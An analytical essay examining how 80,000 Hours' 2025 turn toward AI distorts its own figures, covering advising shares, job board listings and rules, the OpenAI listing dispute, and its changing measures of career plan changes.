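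An AI that could do all white-collar work would easily meet the "competent AGI" definition, which requires only the level of the median skilled adult. If these forecasts are right, AGI as 80,000 Hours defines it has at least a 35–65% chance of arriving two years before the original date of 2030. The main evidence is an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

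*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader set of forecasts. Todd reviewed his article on AGI by 2030, published the month of the announcement, and forecasts he made later that year. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most AI experts and professional forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. The stall that Harnes worried about has not happened, and the conditions untanglerfish proposed for returning 80,000 Hours to its old focus have not come close to being met.

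Shorter timelines strengthen the case for working on AI but weaken the case for slow ways of getting people into it. The average delay between hearing of 80,000 Hours and making an important career change is two years, so a student who discovers the career guide in December 2026 would change direction around the end of 2028. If the new forecasts are right, that would be after the most important period. 80,000 Hours had already cited the growing likelihood of transformative AI arriving soon as one reason for restarting headhunting, which can have an effect sooner. Approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety follows the same logic.

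### The break in the figures

The decision changed what 80,000 Hours does and what its figures measure. From 2025, a rise in the share of its advisees or listings that involve AI could reflect more people moving into AI, 80,000 Hours selecting more AI-related advisees or listings, or both.

Suppose advisors hold 1,000 calls in a year, 600 of them with people mainly interested in AI. The next year they raise the bar, hold 800 calls, and make the whole cut among people with other interests. They still speak to 600 people about AI, but AI's share of calls has gone from 60% to

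600 / 800 = 75%,

although nobody has become more interested in AI. More generally, if AI had a share a of the calls and advisors cut a fraction c of them, all from other problems, its new share is a / (1 − c). With a 20% cut, an initial share of 80% would become 100%. If advisors cut equally from both groups, the share would not change at all. 80,000 Hours has not published a breakdown that would show where between these extremes the real cut fell.

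Counting AI calls instead of measuring their share solves this part of the problem, since the count stays at 600. But it doesn't correct for the new outreach, which adds AI calls directly. Some of those calls may lead to career changes that would not otherwise have happened, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole increase as an artefact. An engineer who takes an AI safety job after an unexpected invitation has moved into the field, even if nobody can tell whether she would have done so anyway.

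People interested in other problems can also disappear from the data without changing their plans. If Birnbaum's group sends its students to Probably Good, a student who wants to work on global health no longer appears among 80,000 Hours' applicants, and 80,000 Hours probably won't hear about it if she later finds a job in that field. A fall in 80,000 Hours' global health figures after 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that effective altruists had left the field.

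The audience has changed too. Someone who watches a film about AI on YouTube and then applies for advice may know nothing about effective altruism. If "AI-first" marketing and video bring in many such people, 80,000 Hours could help more people into AI safety each year while the number of effective altruists among them stayed flat or fell.

A simple comparison of the periods before and after April 2025 would also be unreliable, because the shift to AI was gradual. Headhunting concentrated on AI from its restart in 2023, and advising had favoured AI for several years before the bar rose further. The website, podcast and job board changed over the months after the announcement. The best partial check would be the interests of everyone who applies for advice, including people advisors turn down, because the higher bar does not affect who applies. However, 80,000 Hours publishes only the total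 number of applications, and a site full of AI articles will also influence who applies.

### Did the decision lead or follow?

Most of the dates suggest that the decision followed a shift towards AI that was already under way. 80,000 Hours said it had restarted headhunting in 2023 because there were more promising jobs, particularly in AI safety, policy and security, so employers were creating these jobs at least two years before the announcement. Many of the organisation's staff already considered AI their most important priority, and Fenwick said the strategy continued the direction 80,000 Hours had been going in for many years. A commenter on BiologyTranslated's post went further, saying the strategy codified what had long been true, since the movement's most influential and engaged people had always focused on AI.

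80,000 Hours may still have moved further towards AI than the average effective altruist. The forum user zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, cited survey results in which most effective altruists did not name existential risk as their top cause. He was also puzzled that 80,000 Hours had given factory farming more prominence only a few months before. Koehler thought the organisation's greater emphasis on existential risks had influenced the movement, so 80,000 Hours may have helped to create the trend it later followed.

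It is too early to measure how much the 2025 decision added. Headhunting and direct approaches could have placed people within months. But people take an average of two years to change careers after finding 80,000 Hours, so most career changes in 2025 and 2026 will have come from people who found it before the announcement.

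## What the job board lists

80,000 Hours can list a vacancy only if an employer wants to fill it, whereas it can change its problem rankings and strategy on its own. The job board could therefore show whether hiring for AI safety work has grown, as long as staff choose the listings in much the same way each year.

### How a vacancy gets onto the board

80,000 Hours staff regularly check the recruitment pages of organisations they know, and other people send in vacancies. According to the board's FAQ, a reviewer normally spends less than a minute on a job if the employer and type of role are familiar. Unfamiliar ones take longer, and staff sometimes ask an outside expert.

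Staff label the jobs they accept by problem area, skill and experience. In August 2026, for example, AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), advertised for an alignment research manager. 80,000 Hours labelled the job "AI safety & policy", "Management" and "Strategy", and marked it as open to people with one to nine years' experience.

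The board lists jobs that help solve one of the problems 80,000 Hours prioritises, and jobs that give someone the skills, contacts and credentials to work on one later. Some jobs of the second kind are labelled "Career development". Barnes, who runs the board, gives the examples of learning about policy at a think tank and getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation. 80,000 Hours also expects experience to be a main benefit of many junior jobs labelled by problem, so a junior job under "AI safety & policy" may do little about AI risk at first. The forum user Yonatan criticised the board for not making clear which jobs were high-impact in themselves, but wrote in September 2023 that later changes had mostly resolved the problem.

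80,000 Hours asks readers not to draw conclusions from a job's absence from the board. It knows it misses jobs at new organisations, jobs outside the US and UK, and jobs at employers too large for staff to review every vacancy. Listings can also disappear for reasons unrelated to hiring. After reading news about Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, Barnes took down its listings without announcing the decision.

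### AI's share of the listings

The board published 1,820 vacancies in 2020, 3,212 in 2021, 4,317 in 2022, 5,210 in 2023 and 5,498 in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. The monthly averages for AI come from a newsletter of March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which puts them at 63 roles in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Together, the two sets of figures give AI's share:

2023: 63 × 12 / 5,210 = 756 / 5,210 ≈ 15%

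2024: 105 × 12 / 5,498 = 1,260 / 5,498 ≈ 23%

These shares are approximate, because 80,000 Hours published the two series separately and may not have counted vacancies the same way in both. If they are about right, AI accounted for all of the board's growth in 2024, the year before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. AI roles rose by 504 while the total rose by only 288, so listings for other roles fell by 216, or about 5%.

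The yearly averages make the growth look later than it was. AI postings climbed throughout 2023 and levelled off in 2024, so much of the 67% difference between the two years comes from low numbers in early 2023. Postings reached a new record in January 2025.

Direct counts for later years are scarce, but it is possible to estimate one for AI. In 2026, 80,000 Hours shared the board's records with a fellow on the Astra Fellowship, a programme for people entering AI safety, who analysed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. If these are the same kind of roles as in the newsletter, subtracting the earlier ones leaves the number for the last 14.2 months. At 63 a month, the part of 2023 after 13 March contributed about 609, so

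3,654 − 609 − 1,260 = 1,785, and 1,785 / 14.2 ≈ 126 a month.

Postings were rising in 2023, so 609 is probably too low. Even if all 756 of the 2023 roles came after 13 March, the later average would still be 115 a month. AI postings therefore seem to have grown by 10–20% from 2024 to the following period, much less than the year before. If the board still published 5,000 to 5,500 vacancies a year, about 25–30% of them were in AI.

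The only direct count for 2025 is for biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons). Barnes broke down the year's biosecurity roles by experience, and the figures add up to 287, about a fifth of the estimated number for AI. Barnes may have made the comment before the year ended, however.

80,000 Hours also has a page of featured organisations, which is weighted much more heavily towards AI. In November 2026 it listed 54 entries, 47 of which (87%) carried the AI label. The other seven dealt with biosecurity, nuclear security, relations between China and the West, or effective altruism itself, and no entry had a label for global health, animal welfare or climate change. After its change of strategy, 80,000 Hours redesigned the page to focus on employers that could help AGI go well, so the 87% reflects what it wants to promote and is about three times AI's share of vacancies.

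### The rule change of July 2026

In July 2026 the board stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board did this because Barnes had come to think that the year's AI models showed faster progress than expected, that a plateau was now very unlikely, and that experienced people would do much more good in roles connected with transformative AI. The board did not change its rules for biosecurity, nuclear security, research on big strategic questions or building effective altruism.

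The board kept entry-level and junior roles in the three areas and slightly widened its criteria for them. Barnes hopes that people who take these jobs will learn useful habits, such as thinking in terms of expected value, and later work on AI. The board may therefore list a junior job at a global health charity partly as training for AI work, though the charity considers it a global health job and any count by problem area will include it under global health.

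Barnes accepted that work in the three areas is still more tractable, but did not think this outweighed the urgency of AI. Barnes also answered the objection that some people are better suited to other problems, saying that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every area needs operations, strategy and communications staff. That argument is convincing for an operations manager, but less so for someone who has spent 15 years studying malaria. The board now has no global health jobs for that person.

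AI's share of listings will tend to rise from July 2026 even if no employer changes its hiring. The wider criteria for junior roles will offset some of the effect, and 80,000 Hours reported no dramatic drop in listings unrelated to AI. The safest comparison of listings before and after that date would use only entry-level and junior roles, though the criteria for those also changed slightly.

According to the announcement, roughly 88% of users since the 2025 change of strategy had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two. The 88% is much higher than AI's share of listings, but the two percentages measure different things, and the 88% probably includes clicks on biosecurity and other areas that 80,000 Hours regards as part of the same transition.

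What people click on also depends on what they see first. One of the board's display orders scores each job in proportion to

(r + 1) / d^1.1,

where r is the staff's rating and d is the number of working days since publication. A job whose r + 1 is five times another's stays ahead of it until it is more than four times as old. If staff give AI jobs higher ratings, users of that display order will see them nearer the top and probably click on them more. Even so, a figure of 88% is hard to explain by display order alone, and most users probably did come to the board for AI-related work.

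### Which employers and which skills

The 3,654 postings came from 540 organisations. The fellow who analysed them sorted some employers into four categories, mostly by simple rules, such as treating any organisation with "university" or "college" in its name as academic.

| Employer | Postings | Share of all 3,654 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 18% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 12% |
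| Public institutions | 386 | 11% |
| Academia | 229 | 6% |
| Not in any category | 1,954 | 53% |

The four categories cover fewer than half of the postings, so AI companies' lead over nonprofits may not hold across all postings. The nonprofit category contains only 53 organisations. In its analysis of 2023 and 2024, 80,000 Hours found that nonprofits posted the most AI-related jobs for nearly the whole period, though companies and governments were briefly ahead in early 2024. Both results can be right if many of the 1,954 uncategorised postings came from nonprofits. 80,000 Hours added that it might be better at finding jobs at nonprofits because it is one and works closely with others.

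A few employers have a large effect on the totals. Anthropic posted 253 of the jobs at AI companies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, posted 215 of the jobs at public institutions. Together they accounted for 13% of all postings, so a burst of hiring at either could look like growth across the field. They can also skew the apparent demand for particular skills. A third of the institute's postings asked for software engineering, compared with 12% at other public institutions.

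Research was the most common skill, at 43% of all postings. Policy followed at 24%, software engineering at 21%, and operations and information security at about 19% each. One posting can carry several skill labels, so these figures add up to more than 100%. At AI companies, 49% of postings had the information security label and 37% had research. Among 349 leadership roles, 52% had the management label and 9% had research.

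These proportions describe the jobs the board accepted, which can differ a lot from the jobs employers advertised. The difference matters most for AI companies, where 80,000 Hours lists only a small part of the vacancies and favours security work.

### The dispute over OpenAI

People can disagree sharply about whether a job at a company building advanced AI counts as AI safety work. In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had forfeited the trust of people worried about AI. It had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, provided nothing close to that, and disbanded the team when one of its leaders left. It had also widely used agreements that barred people from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. Raemon thought that a few people might still do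 good there, but only with more skill and inside knowledge than 80,000 Hours can assume its job board users have.

In *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative, and had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. But the board was meant to endorse roles, regardless of what staff thought of the employer. After the previous month's news stories, staff had limited the board's OpenAI listings to information security and direct work on safety. Barnes thought the security jobs were worth doing even if OpenAI was reckless, because the world would still be better off if its models didn't leak to competitors.

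The rule used to be looser. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, who then worked for 80,000 Hours, said the board listed non-safety roles at AI companies because they could be the best career step for some readers. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complained that some listed jobs looked like policy lobbying or engineering support. Barnes later described a policy of not posting roles that develop AI capabilities at the leading companies. So the same support role at OpenAI could have counted as an AI listing in early 2024 but not in late 2024.

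In March 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that over the previous year it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. It had tightened its rules for listing OpenAI jobs in the middle of that year. The decline at OpenAI may be real, since many of the company's safety researchers had left, but the stricter rules could explain some of it.

The tighter rules left open how to recognise a safety job. Barnes relied heavily on OpenAI's own descriptions of its teams and did not expect them to be straightforward lies, though staff had declined to list some OpenAI roles that did not seem focused enough on safety. Critics replied that a company with a record of broken promises should not get the benefit of the doubt, and that it could call product work "alignment" without exactly lying.

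One participant was about 55% confident that an OpenAI role described as safety work had much to do with existential safety, and about 25% confident that it would do more good than harm. Another thought 55% was too low for the roles that really seemed to concern existential safety. A third thought there was almost no chance that OpenAI had any role in which every qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities.

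In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board showed 28 open roles at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic, with a note that it lists only safety, policy and security roles at these companies. All 28 OpenAI roles count by that standard. As an illustration, applying the 2024 estimates would leave about 15 if roles must be relevant to existential safety, seven if they must do more good than harm, and none on the strictest view.

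AI's share of listings would have grown from 2023 to 2024 even without OpenAI's postings. If the board removed all AI companies, the 3,654 postings would fall by 18%. The same proportional cut in 2024 would lower AI's share from about 23% to about 20%, still well above the 15% in 2023. OpenAI accounts for at most 392 of the postings, or 11%, because all the AI companies other than Anthropic have 392 between them.

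### From listings to people hired

Many jobs never reach the board because employers fill them privately. Barnes estimates that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Junior and mid-career roles dominate the AI listings, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the listings understate the demand for experienced people. The number of listings would also change if more or fewer employers advertised, even if they hired the same number of people.

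A posting does not always correspond to one job, either. Some advertise several positions, while others repeat an earlier advertisement that failed. The fellow who analysed the 3,654 postings thought this was unlikely to affect the results much, but could not check. In the comments on SiobhanBall (2025), *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, an Animal Advocacy Careers staff member reported that employers had reposted 18% of the roles the organisation considered high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If the higher rate applied to AI safety, the 3,654 postings would represent only about 3,000 separate vacancies.

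Some listings are not vacancies. On 5 May 2023 the board showed 110 open roles in AI safety and policy. Six of the 72 in research or software engineering were expressions of interest, which employers use to collect names for the future, and nine of the 40 in operations were general applications not tied to a particular position. Such listings probably make up a smaller share of yearly totals than of snapshots, because one that stays open all year appears in every snapshot but counts as a single posting. The whole board showed 715 open jobs at one point in 2025 and 909 on 31 August 2026, but some of that increase could come from listings staying open longer.

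The most serious problem with the long-run trend is that staff have become better at finding jobs. The total tripled between 2020 and 2024, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this improvement may have influenced the trends in its AI listings. It has also automated much of the work, more than halving the staff time the board requires. But better searching should have helped other areas too, so it can't easily explain why AI roles rose by two-thirds in 2024 while the rest fell slightly, unless staff shifted their searching towards AI. Comparing postings from the same employers each year would help to separate better searching from growth in AI hiring, although it would leave out new organisations, which matter a lot in a young field.

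Other job boards provide only a limited check on 80,000 Hours' listings. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* says that the board includes most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and most of those highlighted by Probably Good. Growth on that board would therefore largely repeat 80,000 Hours' own choices.

A count of vacancies, however accurate, does not show who filled them. 80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies on the board in 2024 and knows of 142 people who found opportunities through it that year. For the great majority of listings, there is no public record of who was hired or whether that person was an effective altruist.

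SiobhanBall applied for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism and found that each attracted hundreds of candidates. Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied that there were 715 jobs on the board and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 effective altruists. If every job drew 300 applicants, there would be about 214,500 applications, and every effective altruist, even those not looking for work, would have had to send between 21 and 43. Most of the applicants must have come from outside the movement, unless the typical listing gets far fewer than 300.

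Effective altruists may still get a larger share of the jobs than of the applications. Barnes says that roles at effective altruist and AI safety organisations often require a lot of background knowledge that many applicants with excellent credentials lack. That would favour people who have spent years in the movement. But Barnes also says that almost all impactful roles are outside effective altruist organisations. The advantage is probably smaller in those roles.

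Barnes adds that organisations often lack the managers to take on more people. If so, a sudden rise in effective altruists who want to work on AI would mostly increase the number of applicants for each job and hardly change the number of listings.

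## Counts of changed career plans

Counts of changed career plans measure people rather than vacancies. Since 2013, 80,000 Hours has asked its users whether it has changed their career plans, and it has totalled the answers in several ways. A count broken down by problem area would approximate the flow of people into AI.

### The first two definitions

80,000 Hours' first evaluation, *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, counts 107 significant plan changes by December 2013. To qualify, a person had to report a shift of at least 20 percentage points in how likely they were to pursue some mission, cause or next step, and attribute that shift to 80,000 Hours. Staff also had to find a plausible explanation for it.

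80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who sees a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school, then reads an article and shifts to 75% and 25%. This person just meets the threshold, even though medical school was already the more likely choice. In practice, staff counted anyone who said their first choice had changed.

Of the 107 cases, 58 came from a survey of users, 20 from an evaluation of the coaching service (which later became advising), 19 from an earlier blog post and 10 from what staff already knew. About a quarter of the people knew the team personally. 80,000 Hours thought the count was more likely to overstate than understate its influence, because these people supported the organisation and because other effective altruist groups might have changed their plans anyway.

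Staff examined the changes in a random sample of 20 people. Twelve had become more likely to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Six had become more likely to work at an effective altruist organisation, and three to work on reducing existential risk. There was no separate category for AI. If all three in the last group chose AI, that would be 15% of the sample, but with only 20 people the true share could be from about 5% to 35%. One person could appear in several categories, but each percentage is a share of people, all counted equally.

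In 2015, 80,000 Hours dropped the 20% rule, which was hard to apply and did not match what people normally mean by a change of plan. From then on, a change of path counted if the person credited 80,000 Hours with it and expected it to increase their impact. Moving from maths to economics within academia counted, as did staying in the same job and giving away an extra 10% of one's income. Coming to see AI as the most pressing problem did not count unless the person also changed their job, their work within it or their donations. The definition is still too broad as a measure of talent, because an accountant who starts donating to charity has not moved any labour to a new problem.

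80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* gives 453 changes by the end of 2015: 26 recorded in 2013, 74 in 2014 and 353 in 2015. The website's audience more than tripled in 2015, which probably explains much of the increase. The figures for 2013 and 2014 total 100, fewer than the 107 that the first evaluation had already found by the end of 2013. This is partly because 80,000 Hours moved people to a later year if they went on to make a more valuable change, and removed cases that new information contradicted.

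### Points for impact

In October 2015, staff began scoring each plan change by how much extra good they expected it to do. Someone who moved to a highly effective organisation or became a major donor, largely because of 80,000 Hours, typically scored 10. Someone who pledged to give 10% of their income scored 1, and someone who took a job to build skills, without a clear focus on a pressing problem, scored 0.1.

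The number of new plan changes rose by 377% in 2015, but their total score rose by only 120%. This was because most of the new changes were small, and the average score fell from about 2 to 0.9.

By 2018, the scale was 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with negative ratings for changes that made things worse. In notes to its review of that year, 80,000 Hours called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan change points", or IASPC. A change rated N is worth N points, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 make

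2 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 21 points.

Users reported changes to their career plans in online surveys or when staff followed up with people they had advised. Staff then rated each change based on how likely it was to have happened without 80,000 Hours and how much it increased the good the person would do. For the most valuable changes, staff also interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and usually asked donors and relevant organisations what the change was worth. For example, if someone had gone into AI safety research, staff would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess that person's potential.

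Typical changes rated 100 included becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. A person who started graduate school aiming to work on AI safety would typically get 10, as would someone with roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in a career rated 100.

The points recorded in a year can include points for career changes made in earlier years. Suppose someone receives coaching in 2013 and then changes careers, and staff rate the change 1 in 2014. If staff learn more and raise the rating to 10 in 2015, the total for 2015 goes up by nine.

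Staff could also revise the past. In December 2016, 80,000 Hours (2016) had tracked just over 1,500 points. Two years later, its figures for the same period added up to

93 + 266 + 614 + 1,084 = 2,057.

Most of the difference probably comes from the ratings of 100 and 1,000, which it had introduced in the meantime.

### The results for 2018

80,000 Hours published the most detailed set of totals in its review of 2018.

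| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New changes rated 1 | 13 | 57 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 487 |
| New changes rated 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| New changes rated 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| New changes rated 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Points added | 93 | 266 | 614 | 1,084 | 2,211 | 1,713 |

The ratings do not add up exactly to the points because an upgraded change adds only the difference between its old and new ratings, and a downgraded one subtracts points.

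In 2018, staff gave ten new career plan changes a rating of 100, as many as in all earlier years combined. Total points still fell by 23%, mainly because staff had rated one person's change 1,000 in 2017. That change accounted for up to 45% of 2017's points. Without it, the total would have risen by 31% in 2018.

The lower ratings also fell largely because of how staff collected and judged the reports. 80,000 Hours removed several prominent requests to fill in its impact survey, and the number of people completing it fell from 6,680 to 3,909. The number of changes rated 1 fell more slowly, so it rose from 9.5 to about 12.5 per 100 completed surveys. Staff had also become stricter about what deserved a 10, and thought this might have lowered the 2018 figure by about 20%. Correcting for that would give about 48 changes, almost the same as the 50 in 2017.

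The size of the fall depends on the weights. 80,000 Hours thought that more accurate values for the four ratings were 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000. With those values, the fall is 33% for the same people and careers.

The rise in changes rated 100 is more informative, but it mostly reflects earlier years. 80,000 Hours found that people took about a year after joining its newsletter to report a plan change, and another two years on average to reach a rating of 100. The ten people in the 2018 figure would therefore typically have joined around 2015.

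### A higher bar for AI research

Staff also sorted the top plan changes by career path. They found that moves into technical AI research had declined, which they attributed to their decision to raise the bar for recommending it.

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that in early 2018, some leading people in AI safety told the staff that a technical researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten in its published advice, but remained unsure. By then, some people it had advised in 2017 were following recommendations it would no longer have given them. It regretted not looking into this earlier, although it thought a machine learning degree left them with good alternatives, such as AI policy.

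In the comments on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* (Todd, 2021), the forum user EdoArad quotes 80,000 Hours' guesses about why 2017 produced more plan changes than 2018 or 2019. One was that advisors had encouraged AI safety work more forcefully in 2017, and 80,000 Hours added that they had probably pushed some people too hard. Other guesses were that the website had reached a new audience, that the main advisor was unusually effective, and that the estimates were wrong.

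The number of plan changes towards AI research could therefore rise in 2017 and fall in 2018 without any change in how many people wanted to do it. Suppose 40 people a year ask about AI research, and eight of them could get into a top-three programme. Advisors who encourage all 40 will record many more plan changes than advisors who encourage only those eight.

A fall in technical research also doesn't have to mean a fall in AI work as a whole, since people may choose other AI careers. Of the seven people whose stories 80,000 Hours told in the 2018 review and its notes, four had moved into AI, and three of those worked on policy or governance. One of the three, Cullen, was a law student who had planned to work in corporate, environmental or prison law until an advisor suggested AI policy. Another, Carina Prunkl, had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. The fourth person,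 Zac Kenton, was a former theoretical physicist who had moved into technical research. 80,000 Hours chose these cases as illustrations, so four out of seven is not an estimate of AI's share.

### Why points cannot give AI's share of people

All the changes rated 100 by the end of 2018, and most of those rated 10, were in global catastrophic risks or "meta" areas such as building effective altruism. Staff gave higher ratings to people who moved into the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, so these areas would have a large share of the highly rated changes even if few people chose them.

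Suppose ten people change their plans. One moves into AI and gets a rating of 100, while the other nine move into other areas and get a rating of 1 each. AI has 10% of the people and

100 / (100 + 9) ≈ 92%

of the points.

More generally, if AI has a share p of the people, and their average rating is k times that of everyone else, its share of the points is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If p is 10%, AI's share of the points is 10% when k is 1, 53% when k is 10, and 92% when k is 100. Working out AI's share of people from its share of points therefore requires knowing k, which depends on how 80,000 Hours compares problems.

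If the organisation becomes more convinced that AI matters, it may also raise k. Doubling k from 10 to 20 would increase AI's share of the points from 53% to 69%, even if nobody changed jobs. Citing both the points and the problem ranking as evidence of a shift towards AI would therefore partly count the same opinion twice.

Outsiders would probably misjudge k. In early 2020, Brenton Mayer informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists about 80,000 Hours' views, and then asked its staff. The effective altruists thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-run future, two to five times as highly as it did. If k were 10 and an outsider estimated it at 20 to 50, they would conclude from AI's 53% of the points that it had 2–5% of the people, when the true figure would be 10%.

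The ratings can also understate AI's share of the talent. They depend on how likely someone was to change careers anyway, so a brilliant researcher who was already on her way into AI safety could add few points or none, even though she is one more person in the field. A donor who expected to earn more than $1 million a year and give to a fund for the long-run future could get a rating of 100 without working on AI.

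### The case for rating careers

80,000 Hours introduced ratings to measure how much good it was doing, because it believes that a few careers account for most of it. It estimated that changes rated 100 or more made up about 70% of its impact, although they were only 21 of the 2,140 changes it had recorded by the end of 2018, or about 1%. A raw count of plan changes could rise because more people had pledged to give, even if fewer had moved into the careers 80,000 Hours most wanted to fill.

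80,000 Hours staff wrote case studies of the top plan changes. In a later round, a third party did the interviews so that people would feel less pressure to flatter the organisation. Staff tended to give low ratings to plans that had not yet produced results, and lowered a rating if the person did not follow through. In 2018 they downgraded seven changes that they had earlier rated 10. They also began to record negative changes formally and found five, though they thought there were probably more.

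But someone counting the effective altruists who work on AI would count a junior AI policy officer whose move rates a 10 the same as a research director whose move rates a 100. The ideal data for this would be a list of everyone who had taken a new job, the problem they worked on, and whether they were still in the job.

80,000 Hours also made large errors about career changes it had studied closely. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at its main funder, Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise, some gave 80,000 Hours a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the recorded changes by a factor of two.

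Staff had already reduced their estimates, in some cases by 80% or more, to account for the chance that a person would have made the same move anyway or made it later. After Cotra's follow-up, they concluded that they had still overestimated how easily they could change the long-term direction of a career, especially for people who already had ties to effective altruism. Five changes that had once rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard, equal to almost a quarter of the 21 recorded by the end of 2018.

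Cotra's correction affects estimates of what 80,000 Hours caused, but not of where people work. If someone who joined an AI safety team would have done so anyway, 80,000 Hours gets no credit for the move, even though that person still works on the team.

### Two new measures

80,000 Hours stopped using IASPC in 2019. Besides the overestimates, it had found that its ratings were sometimes inconsistent, that many donors did not find the points useful, and that the points often did not help it choose between its own projects. It replaced IASPC with two measures, one for the most valuable careers and one for a wider group.

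The unit for the most valuable careers is the DIPY, or "discounted impact-adjusted peak year". EdoArad, in the same thread on Todd's announcement, relays the definition of one DIPY as roughly the value, discounted for time, that a promising person produces in one year at the peak of their career. The benchmark is someone who takes an effective altruist approach and holds a position such as a postdoc on a top problem at one of the world's 30 best universities, or one of the 20 most important operations jobs in the top problem areas. A doctoral student in machine learning at a top-three university who aims to work on AI safety or policy also qualifies.

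DIPYs can capture the gain when someone starts a career earlier than they otherwise would, which 80,000 Hours thinks is often all its help achieves. Michael Page, a former lawyer who became a policy adviser at OpenAI, estimated that 80,000 Hours led him to enter such work two years earlier. For someone at the benchmark level, gaining two peak years would be worth up to about two DIPYs, less the discount and the value of what they would otherwise have learnt in that time. Two people who each start one year earlier would give the same total, so a DIPY total can't be converted into a number of people. Someone who starts early but would have joined eventually doesn't increase the number of people in the field in the long run.

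The calculation also takes a lot of judgement. Mayer wrote that two people rating the same case often disagreed, and that one person could give it different ratings at different times. The case studies are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

The measure for the wider group is the "criteria-based plan change" (CBPC). Staff check each report against fixed criteria instead of estimating its value, which is quicker and leaves less room for disagreement. Each CBPC counts as one, so a breakdown by problem would directly show AI's share of people.

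In the 2020 review, Todd reported 188 CBPCs and a net gain of 11 "top plan changes", the cases that staff study in depth. Staff had added 12 cases and removed an earlier one after re-examining it. Neither number continues the IASPC series. The 11 top changes in 2020 also had to meet a stricter standard of evidence than the ten changes rated 100 in 2018.

### Who gets the credit

All these measures work less well when several groups help the same person. In its notes on 2018, 80,000 Hours gave the example of an imaginary career changer, Sally, whose change of plan is worth 50 units of value. Group A spends 49 hours helping her and group B spends one.

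Suppose first that Sally needs both groups, and would not have changed her plans if either had been missing. Without A the 50 units would not exist, so A's counterfactual impact is 50. The same is true of B, so the two groups can claim

50 + 50 = 100

units for a change worth 50, and B gets as much credit for one hour as A gets for 49. Now suppose that either group's help would have been enough by itself. If A had not existed, B would have persuaded her, and the other way round. Each group's counterfactual impact is zero, and so is their total, although Sally has changed careers and at least one of them must have helped.

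Splitting the credit equally would give each group 25 units in both cases and always add up to the right total, but it would reward B's single hour as much as A's 49. 80,000 Hours found major problems with every other way of sharing credit it had considered, so it kept counterfactual impact as the least bad option.

Counts of people from different organisations can overlap. If Sally moves into AI safety and needed help from two organisations to do so, each can truthfully report one more person in the field, and anyone who adds their counts together will get two. If help from either one would have been enough, and both apply a strict counterfactual test, neither will report her.

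This probably happens often. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the changes it described had also required many other people's efforts, since an advisor often suggests a path and then introduces the person to experts who give further help. It also asked people with a rating of 100 what had mattered most to their change. Of the 13 who answered in 2017 and 2018, five named one-on-one advice and four named talking to someone in the community. The organisation's own services also overlap. It estimated that it would have to divide its figures for changes linked to advising by two or three to isolate the effect of advising.

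### The 2022 user survey

The largest published count of CBPCs comes from a 2022 survey by 80,000 Hours. Forum user Vaidehi Agarwalla quotes the main results in a comment on *80,000 Hours two-year review* (80000_Hours, 2023). In the survey, 1,021 respondents said the organisation had increased their impact. Staff identified 266 of them as CBPCs, meaning they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

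The 30% rule lets in people who would probably have made the same move anyway. If all 266 were exactly at the threshold and judged their own chances correctly, 80,000 Hours would have caused about

0.3 × 266 ≈ 80

of the moves. If they were all certain that it had made the difference, it would have caused all 266. Staff considered 19 of the cases the most impressive, judging by its influence on the move and the promise of the new career, and another 69 moderately impressive. That leaves 178, or two-thirds, in neither group.

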